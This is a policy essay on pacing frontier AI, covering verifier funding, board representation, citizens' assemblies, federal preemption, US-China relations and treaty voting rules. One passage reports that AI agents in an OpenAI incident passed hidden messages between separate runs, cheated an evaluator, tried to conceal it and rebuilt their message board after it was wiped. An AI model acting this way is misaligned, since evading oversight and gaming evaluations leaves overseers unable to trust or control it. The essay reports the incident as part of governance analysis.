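Pooled fees would be simple to collect. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers for the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that fee to pay verifiers. If five developers each spent $30 billion a year on AI, a 0.1% levy would raise $150 million. For comparison, an earlier draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A proportional levy would also cost smaller companies less than a flat fee.

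Assigning verifiers at random would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one. Suppose there are four licensed verifiers and one is lenient. If developers choose, the lenient verifier will win most of the contracts, and the others will feel pressure to imitate it. If the regulator drew a verifier at random for every six-monthly report, a developer would get the lenient one a quarter of the time, but would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting it four times in a row. But each new verifier would have to learn the company's systems, so changing every six months would waste time. A two-year term, with a different verifier repeating some of the tests, would be more practical. In 2010 the US Senate voted for something similar for credit-rating agencies, whose clients also chose and paid them, but the final law required only a study, and regulators never adopted the idea.

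Cooling-off periods are meant to keep verifiers and officials from favoring a laboratory in the hope of a job there. US law bars senior bank examiners from joining a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their post. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, so the industry is already familiar with the idea. A year is a long time in AI, and a strict ban could drive away the few people able to do the work. The government could pay verifiers and officials while they wait. It should also make anyone who arrives from a laboratory sell their shares in it and stay out of decisions about it for a time.

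The least burdensome remedy is to publish companies' lobbying contacts with the pacing body. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, generally requires people who lobby it privately about a pending rule to file a summary of what they said. A pacing body could do the same and publish any draft text a company gave it, withholding only details that would help an attacker. Researchers could then compare a developer's wording with the final rule, the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. They could also see whether a chief executive who publicly calls for a slowdown asks officials for something else in private.

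## Representation: smaller developers, independent scientists and the public

A public record of lobbying would show who had reached the officials, but smaller developers, scientists and ordinary people would still have no part in the decision. A law can give them a voice in several forms. A vote lets a group help decide the result. A seat without a vote lets it read the papers and argue its case. A right to be consulted and answered obliges officials to reply to objections with reasons, and a right to trigger review lets the group have a decision reconsidered. The right form for each group depends on what it knows and what it stands to gain.

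### Smaller and open-weight developers

Smaller developers know what a rule costs to obey and how it affects companies that build on other people's models. Staged release can hurt them because the first customers for a restricted model tend to be large. If a start-up has enough money for a year and waits 90 days for a model that its bigger competitor received as a trusted partner, it loses about a quarter of the time it can fund.

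Companies that the law exempts can also face compliance costs. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that Amodei praises two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for sparing companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that the exemption frees them from higher costs. They may be right, since a large customer can require them by contract to meet the same standards, and investors will ask what happens when the company grows.

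A common ceiling on capabilities would give smaller developers time to catch up, which a cap on each company's yearly gain would not. Even then, smaller developers that learn from the leader's models will slow down when the leader does.

Open-weight developers let anyone download, run and modify their models, so a stop order has to come before release. They cannot promise to monitor users and block the dangerous ones, as a developer that sells access can, so they will often face a longer wait at the same level of capability. That wait also delays outside researchers, who can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In July many companies signed a statement calling openness possibly one of the most important paths to AI safety and security, according to SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026). Its supporters included the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft, so a seat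 reserved for "open-weight developers" could easily go to an ally of a very large company.

The usual way to protect small companies is to tier their duties, as the FRONTIER Act does by compute, revenue and spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing each threshold to fit the policy's goal, and replacing the measure itself if it stops working. On that reasoning, company size is a better guide to who can afford an audit than to who may publish dangerous weights. A small company with a dangerous model should face the same stop as a large one, and an industry levy should pay for the testing.

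Audrey Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, would sort AI by use instead. Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first digital minister, compares AI to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang argues that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that compute meant for the least understood systems should go to areas known to be safe. This approach is attractive for small companies, most of which work on safe uses, but it is difficult to apply at the frontier, where the same model translates documents and finds security flaws.

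Smaller developers should be able to vote on general rules and to trigger a review when they lose access to a model. They should not vote on whether to delay a particular rival's model, because they would profit from the delay.

### Independent scientists

Scientists can tell whether a test measured what officials think it measured. Two official panels already exist, and they choose their members differently.

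The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the first panel from more than 2,600 candidates in February 2026, over American objections.

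The panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI incident, on 21 September. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, the agents passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

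The brief gave governments of countries without a frontier AI laboratory an assessment that neither OpenAI nor the US government had written. It appeared two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a UN body but much too slow for a stop order. The panel also cannot order a stop, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

In the EU, the Commission appoints up to 60 experts to its scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. The AI Act requires them to be independent of every AI provider and to declare their interests publicly. They can send the Commission formal alerts, but they depend on it for their appointments. The UN's method avoids that dependence, but it involves governments in the choice.

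Independent scientists are hard to find in this field. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer scientists at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could establish had taken money from large technology companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who have worked with a frontier model.

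In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended a workable compromise for groups writing clinical guidelines, in which people with conflicts of interest make up only a minority of members and the chair has none. On a pacing body, scientists who are currently paid by a frontier developer or hold its shares should not vote. Those who received grants from a developer in the past should disclose them and recuse themselves when the body discusses that developer's model. Scientists should also disclose money from foundations that campaign about AI risk. They need a legal right of access to models, since laboratories could otherwise favour friendly researchers by giving them access, without paying them anything.

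### What the public wants, and who says so

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. The president Americans elected has nonetheless rejected a slowdown. But the polls worded their questions differently, and people who said AI was moving too fast did not say how long they would wait for a new medicine that a slowdown might delay.

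Others have offered to speak for the public. All 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) work for frontier AI companies. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to entrusting pacing to an industry leader whose company is winning the race. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has a broader group of endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such organisations know their members' concerns well, but the rest of the public did not choose them as representatives.

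### Landemore's citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly avoids that problem by choosing ordinary people by lot, usually with quotas so that they resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. They hear experts, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Tang, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes one for pacing. She thinks the AI race looks more like a "stag hunt" than a simple prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare and ruin the hunt for the rest. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

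To illustrate how much trust this takes, suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a developer if all the others do too and nothing otherwise, while racing is worth 3 either way. The developer should slow down only if it sees more than a 75% chance that all the others will. With three rivals deciding independently, it must be about 91% sure of each (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

Landemore concludes that developers need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Evaluators hired by the laboratories to judge them against the laboratories' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. She proposes that the witness be an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

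The argument depends on every developer preferring a shared slowdown to a lead of its own. A developer that thinks the danger is small may assign a value of 6, instead of 3, to racing ahead of rivals that have slowed. It then faces a real prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty might persuade it to slow down but a witness will not.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published in August, Landemore proposes asking people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The process would begin with a chatbot consultation, which could produce a draft within months. People would then deliberate with one another online, and finally local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal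 Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which has gained influence over decades. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to preferential arrangements for chips.

So the assembly would write a standard, and somebody else would have to decide whether a particular model met it. The assembly would also be least independent at the start, because its first consultation would run on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Meta, the only ones that can reach a billion people quickly. Landemore concedes that these companies' models tend to compress the world's moral diversity, and that a draft by one model would trace back to the laboratory that built it. Only governments and companies could impose the penalties for refusing.

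The US government would also have little reason to obey a global assembly chosen by lot. In an assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese and four American. Such an assembly might still provide credible evidence of what people around the world think. One met in 2021 to discuss climate change and presented its declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but the negotiators had no duty to reply.

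### What assemblies have achieved

The OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemNext's *AI governance*. Ireland's are the best known because some of them led to binding votes. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, recommended legalising same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. Its Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, made up of 99 citizens and a judge as chair, spent five weekends on abortion, and 64% of members voted to allow it for any reason. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban on abortion.

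Irish governments have not followed every recommendation, and voters do not always agree with the assemblies. In 2024 the government held referendums on family and care that stemmed from a later assembly but used the government's own wording. Voters rejected both, with 68% voting no on family and 74% on care.

Between October 2019 and June 2020, the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met over seven weekends and made 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly. President Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. He immediately rejected three, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. When the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Macron's promise did not say who had to do what by when, so he could keep parts of it and drop the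 rest.

Taiwan provides the closest test on AI. In 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about deepfakes in fraudulent online advertisements, and chose 447 people to deliberate. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak, and each group could pass on only ideas that all its members could accept. That July, Taiwan passed a law making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. The result is encouraging, but this account comes from Tang, the minister who ran the exercise, and pacing AI divides people much more than scam advertisements, which hardly anybody defends. Organisers can also correct a sample for age or region, but they cannot easily correct for the enthusiasm of people who answer a text from the government.

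The laboratories' own consultations have involved far more people but given them less power. Landemore reports that Anthropic trained an experimental model in 2023 on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and that it was less biased in some areas than the standard version. Yet a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams to test methods of public input, but *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* (a critical forum essay) finds no connection between their work and OpenAI's decisions to release models. Meta consulted nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* identifies a weakness common to these efforts, which is that the laboratories set the agenda and don't have to act on the results.

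### Expertise, speed, secrecy and accountability

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* accepts that an assembly would be bad at ruling on particular models, which most objections assume it would do. Diagnosing an incident takes specialist knowledge and speed, and the details may be dangerous to share. An assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and for what benefits, setting the limits of emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether officials respected them.

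This division answers the objection about speed, because officials can act within hours under limits that citizens set months earlier. It also answers most of the objection about secrecy, because citizens can judge whether getting a new cancer drug a year sooner is worth a 1% chance of disaster without seeing classified tests. Reviewing a past order may require secret evidence, but a few members with security clearance could read it and tell the others whether the official reasons were honest.

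Accountability is harder to secure, because voters can remove a senator who makes a bad decision but not a member of an assembly. That is tolerable if assemblies only advise and elected legislators have to vote on the advice. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* raises a more basic question, which is why the discussion settled on deliberation and lotteries. It favours a view of politics based on "contentious publics", meaning people who organise and fight for what they want. A union can keep pressing the government to honour a promise after an assembly has dissolved. Tang also acknowledges that most people never get an invitation and need other ways to take part. Organised groups should therefore keep their own right to petition and receive an answer.

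### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The EU has tried to bring all these groups into one process. Its AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission invited outsiders to help write. Nearly 1,000 took part, including model providers, companies that use their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and drafted the code. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, two months late.

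Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. In the large online meetings, they mostly submitted questions through an app and voted for the ones they liked. Model providers could do the same, but they also had separate workshops with the chairs. One reason for the workshops was that providers would have to carry out the code and knew which tests were feasible. The watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the workshops privileged access.

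Civil society groups objected most to changes to the list of risks. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, developers had to assess only four. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to an optional list. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest, and legislators who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission. The final code partly addressed these objections by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

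Automated AI research also stopped being listed as a separate risk, with much less protest, and remained only as a capability that developers should take into account. It was the risk most relevant to pacing, but few of the civil society groups worked on it, so fewer participants argued for listing it than for listing discrimination.

The evidence doesn't show whether the workshops caused the change. The chairs had a legal argument for it, because the AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate. The providers also didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The chairs explained their revisions in general terms without answering each submission, so outsiders could not tell which arguments had persuaded them. A pacing body could still meet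 developers separately if it published minutes, offered other groups the same time, and answered each main objection in writing before adopting a rule.

### A model board

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once suggested adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the board with one, according to Democracy Without Borders. A public body could also combine appointees and citizens. For example, Congress could create a board with 11 votes, whose agreement officials would need before renewing a stop order or changing a threshold.

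| Group | Votes | Who chooses them | How others could co-opt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3 | The president, with the Senate's consent | A president appoints loyalists, or a laboratory offers them jobs. |
| Independent scientists | 3 | The National Academies, after an open call | Laboratories offer friendly researchers grants or early access. |
| Smaller developers | 2 | Companies below the "large" threshold, with one seat for those that publish weights | A frontier developer invests in the company or offers to buy it. |
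| Members of the public | 3 | A draw among the members of a citizens' assembly | Whoever picks the briefings and expert witnesses steers them. |
| Largest developers | 0 | Each names a representative, who gives evidence and leaves before the vote | They are the likeliest to co-opt the others. |

General rules would need six votes from at least three of the voting groups. Officials and scientists have six votes together, but they would still need the vote of a smaller developer or a member of the public to pass a threshold. Any group could be outvoted if the other three agreed.

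When the board voted on a particular model, the smaller developers would step aside and five of the remaining nine votes would decide. The three officials would then need only two of the six votes from outside the government, which is a weak check. If the officials always voted together and each of the other six were equally likely to vote either way, the officials would get their way 89% of the time. Requiring six votes would reduce their chance of extending an order to 66%, but would raise their chance of blocking an extension to 98%. A simple majority seems better while the White House opposes slowing down, because requiring six votes would give its appointees a near-veto. Long, staggered terms for the officials would do more than the voting threshold to keep them from voting as a bloc.

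Three members of the public cannot represent the country. If 30% of people hold a certain view, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the three will share it (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The assembly that backs them would have 150 members. Before each congressional vote on renewing the stop power, it would review the orders issued since the last vote and recommend how much risk the board should accept. Congress would have to vote on the assembly's main recommendations, and the board would have to answer the rest in writing within 60 days.

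The lay members might defer to the scientists and officials beside them. David Farrell and colleagues (2020) found little sign that politicians had dominated the citizens in Ireland's convention, which offers some reassurance. Somebody also has to check the draw. In 2018 the organisers of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven members after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

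People in countries without a frontier developer have no seat on this board, so they would have to exert influence through votes among states. Any three board members who lose a vote should be able to publish their reasons and send the decision to the appeal tribunal, which would have to say within 21 days whether the evidence supported it.

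## Keeping one government from controlling the regime

A board that divides its votes among officials, scientists and citizens would make a pacing regime harder for a president to control. Without such a board, a government could stop the models of companies that oppose it and spare those of companies it favours. But the board would do little for people in other countries, because a country that hosts most of the frontier developers could still set the pace for the rest of the world without consulting other countries.

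### The president and the states under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary issues stop orders and appoints the official who licenses verifiers, and the president can dismiss the secretary. A president who wanted to help one laboratory or punish another would therefore need only the secretary's cooperation.

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar even the president from using other laws against an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not prevent restrictions imposed for other reasons. A president could still cancel a company's contracts or, citing counter-espionage, cut off its foreign customers. The ban probably would not have covered the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic either, because that was based on what the company might do to military systems.

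Other proposals deal with political pressure on AI models' output. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on recommendations to Congress, quotes one that would stop the government from coercing AI providers to change content for "partisan or ideological agendas". The commentary supports the idea but says the executive branch is "currently doing exactly this". An earlier draft of the House bill, the Great American AI Act, called only for the commerce secretary to study such pressure.

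A better protection is to divide the power among people who answer to different voters. The FRONTIER Act does some of this by giving powers to state attorneys general, whom no president can dismiss. Those who opt in receive the verifiers' reports. They can sue a very large developer for up to $1 million per violation per day if it breaks the verification rules, and ask a court to order it to comply.

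However, the US attorney general can block or pause the states' lawsuits by filing his own. If he sues first, the states cannot sue over the same violations while his case is pending. If a state sues first, its case stops until his ends, and it resumes only if a court dismisses his case without a binding resolution on the merits. Suppose a state seeks $200 million from a developer that hid test results for 200 days. An administration friendly to the developer could file its own suit and settle for $2 million in a binding judgment, and the state's case might never restart. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

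State attorneys general also can't request or enforce a stop order, so they can act when an administration ignores dishonest reporting but not when it ignores a dangerous model.

### The fight over state laws

States can also write their own rules unless Congress overrides them, which is called preemption. Congress has argued about preemption since 2025. That year, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws shortened it from ten years to five and tied it to federal broadband money, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as LawAI recounts. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and a month later he issued an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" one. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets, concluded that preemption would still require a bipartisan compromise.

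Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have displaced state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. States would have kept their laws on the use of AI, their general laws and common-law claims for damages. Roll Call reports that the draft would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law requiring summaries of training data. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

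The sponsors then narrowed the clause over seven weeks of consultation. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the result in July, according to Capitol Releases.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Enforce almost any law aimed at AI | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models | Three years |
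| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers about catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting | No limit |
| Amodei's federal floor, November 2026 | Very little, since states could go further in most areas | Not specified |

The FRONTIER Act thus removes less state authority than the June draft did, but removes it permanently. It prevents states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a court could read "new" as exempting laws already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, however, names three such laws as the clause's targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

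The clause is also broader than the regulation that replaces those laws. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, including developers below the federal thresholds. A laboratory exempt from the federal framework and audit because it has almost no revenue would also be exempt from any state version. States would apparently lose their powers on the day the bill became law, a year before developers' first federal frameworks were due. The bill could easily be amended to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready, as one supporter wants, according to Capitol Releases.

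The clause doesn't mention stop orders, and the ban on using other routes binds only federal officials. Read literally, the bill would prevent California from demanding a safety report but might let it suspend a model. A judge could still rule that a state order obstructed the federal scheme, but Congress should not leave the question to the courts.

### A national standard or a federal floor

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that supporters of preemption expect many differing rules to slow innovation. The case for a single standard is especially strong for stop orders. A developer cannot train one version of a model for California and another for Ohio, so a state that halted training would set the pace for people in other states, who have no vote there. Filing incident reports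 with fifty states would also expose details of unfixed security flaws to many more people.

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg argues that independent legislatures come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. He would have Congress set minimum rules for dangers such as threats to national security and leave states free to go further.

Amodei agrees. In a November passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to exceed it "in most areas". He added that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. In June, Anthropic had been more willing to compromise, accepting "surgical" preemption of the safety functions that a federal law covered, provided the law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal. The company's interests do not clearly favor either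 position, since it would have to obey the stricter state laws but could afford to do so more easily than a smaller rival.

The FRONTIER Act leaves child safety to the states and takes over much of the regulation of frontier risk. Mowshowitz would do almost the opposite. He could accept national rules on deepfakes and child safety, but wants states to stay free to respond to frontier risks.

Stan reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws. House plans from November would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one, but it can be hard to decide which law is stronger. If federal law gives large developers 15 days to report an incident, and a state requires only the very largest to report within 24 hours, the state's rule has a shorter deadline but covers fewer companies. A simpler test is whether a company can obey both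 rules. Here it could, by reporting within 24 hours, so both would stand.

The best division of power between the states and the federal government probably depends on the type of rule. Sending an extra report to a state takes little work, and it gives the public a second source if federal officials hide something. A stop affects everyone, so only national bodies should be able to order one. Senators could reasonably fear that this gives a president too much power, but a faster appeal and a required second signature would address that better than letting each state order a stop.

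### Foreign users and the June order

People abroad have even less protection than a state that loses this argument. Lutnick's order in June barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without giving foreign customers notice or a hearing. Most of them could not have made the constitutional arguments available to Anthropic, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

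The FRONTIER Act would not change this. The secretary could restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", so he could again cut off foreigners alone. Only the developer could ask for a hearing, and a company that still had its American customers might decide not to fight the government over the foreign ones.

### Why Beijing called pacing a Cold War tactic

Chinese officials responded angrily to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, describing it as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* (which shares its name with the employees' July statement). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

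This reaction is easy to understand, because the plan could look to Beijing like an offer to slow down together from a country determined to stay ahead. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he warned in September that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also supports three bills meant to restrain China. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have kept China out of international coalitions on AI standards unless the US trade representative certified that it complied with world trade rules.

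China's statements suggest that it objects to American control more than to the idea that AI is dangerous. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, the essay does not commit China to anything, and the planned standards would apply only within China.

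The two governments took one practical step in September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit and the White House announced measures to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline gives neither side power over the other's laboratories, but it could stop one from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. The Cold War precedent is encouraging, as Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing on their first hotline in June 1963.

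### Whether a slowdown gives China the lead

Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that a slowdown would let China catch up. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But a slowdown would also leave Chinese laboratories with less American work to copy, which would slow them to the extent that their progress relies on it.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed. If China makes all its progress independently, it catches up after 18 months. If half of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, that half slows too, and catching up takes 36 months. If all of it comes from copying, China never catches up. Nobody knows the true share, and it would probably fall once Chinese laboratories could no longer rely on copying.

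Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead of some months matters less than compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. He expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, since more compute would mean more AI researchers and workers. He also considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American laboratories divided the US compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as China. A strategy that relies on compute also requires export controls, the part of Amodei's plan that makes pacing least acceptable to Beijing.

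Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the lead is too short in any case. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would prefer that America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

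### The Manchester Compact and a treaty run by two powers

Britain has proposed an international agreement looser than a treaty. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says he will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

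The G20 includes both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil and the African Union, so the compact would give more countries a voice than a bilateral deal. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text. It also can't enforce its agreements, so a government could sign the compact and still cut off every foreign user of a model. The compact's most useful part might be a common format for incident reports, so that the UN's scientific panel could compare them.

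Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something much stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Their agreement has three tiers:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.
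- Training that takes between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone may train smaller models freely.

To enforce this, member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and inspect how people use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that could make the compute limits ineffective, such as work on better training algorithms. People could still use existing models.

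An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues say that this membership reflects where power lies and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect other countries to join out of concern about the danger, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. They argue that the agreement has to be global because an American pause alone might gain about six months, and a deal limited to the two powers perhaps a couple of years.

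This proposal would keep any one government from controlling the regime by giving control to two. If both had to agree, each could protect its own companies from the other, but countries outside the council would have no protection from either. Scher and colleagues say members could expand the council, but the two founders would have little reason to dilute their votes. They also admit that the agreement would give up America's lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries more.

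### How long governments have to agree

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), by a co-author of the proposal, considers whether such an agreement would still be possible later. It lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily each could be reversed. A state that refuses inspections may later accept them, but chips would be hard to find again once they had spread widely. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo.

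The same is true of merely training such a model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run the finished model. Its weights are easy to copy, so no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett reports that estimates of algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold yearly cut in the compute needed for a given capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under a cap of 10^24 in about four years at the slowest rate and in just over one year at the fastest. A treaty that froze the cap would therefore fail within a few years unless its research ban worked, so members need a way to change the cap quickly.

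Barnett also argues that slowing AI requires much the same monitoring as halting it, and that almost any lasting restraint requires rivals to check on each other. Governments could start tracking chips now, before they agree on who gets a vote. But a government could also use warnings that time is running out to justify taking control alone and consulting others later, so early monitoring should not give anyone the power to order a stop.

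### Voting rules from ozone and nuclear treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a voting rule that no single bloc can control. At first, tightening the limits on a chemical required the support of two-thirds of the countries voting, and those countries had to account for at least half of the members' consumption. This gave the largest users considerable influence. In 1990 members replaced the consumption test with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years.

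Once members adopt a tighter limit, it binds all of them, including those that voted against it, usually six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years and advise on substitutes, but they don't vote. Members have settled such changes by consensus, and the voting rule matters mainly because everyone knows it could be used if talks failed.

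AI is harder to regulate than ozone-depleting chemicals were. Ozone levels are easy to measure, and companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. A panel on AI would have to judge dangers that nobody has seen, and most of its experts would have ties to AI labs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, protects its members differently, through the makeup and voting rules of its 35-country board. The outgoing board picks 13 of the countries, largely for their nuclear expertise, so the leading nuclear powers keep their seats. All the agency's members elect the other 22. No country has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against.

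The board can then report a country to the UN Security Council, where five powers do have a veto. The process is slow even when they agree. Iran's secret sites became public in August 2002, the board reported the country in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions that December.

| Design | Who decides | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| US export order | One American official | No foreign government |
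| G20 compact | Every G20 member | Any member |
| Scher and colleagues' council | At first, the United States and China | Either, if both must agree |
| IAEA board | Usually a majority of those voting | No single country, until the case reaches the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds, with a majority in each of two blocs | Half of either bloc |

### A double majority for AI

Suppose 40 countries join an AI agreement. Ten are "hosts", which have frontier developers or make essential chip equipment, and together they own 90% of the world's AI compute. The other 30 own the remaining 10%. For simplicity, compute is split equally within each group. The table shows what would happen under three rules to a proposal to lower the cap on training. Under the double majority, the proposal needs 27 votes in all, including at least six hosts and 16 of the others.

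| Countries in favour | Two-thirds of countries | Two-thirds of compute | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 hosts, no others | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| No hosts, all 30 others | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 7 hosts and 20 others | Passes | Passes | Passes |

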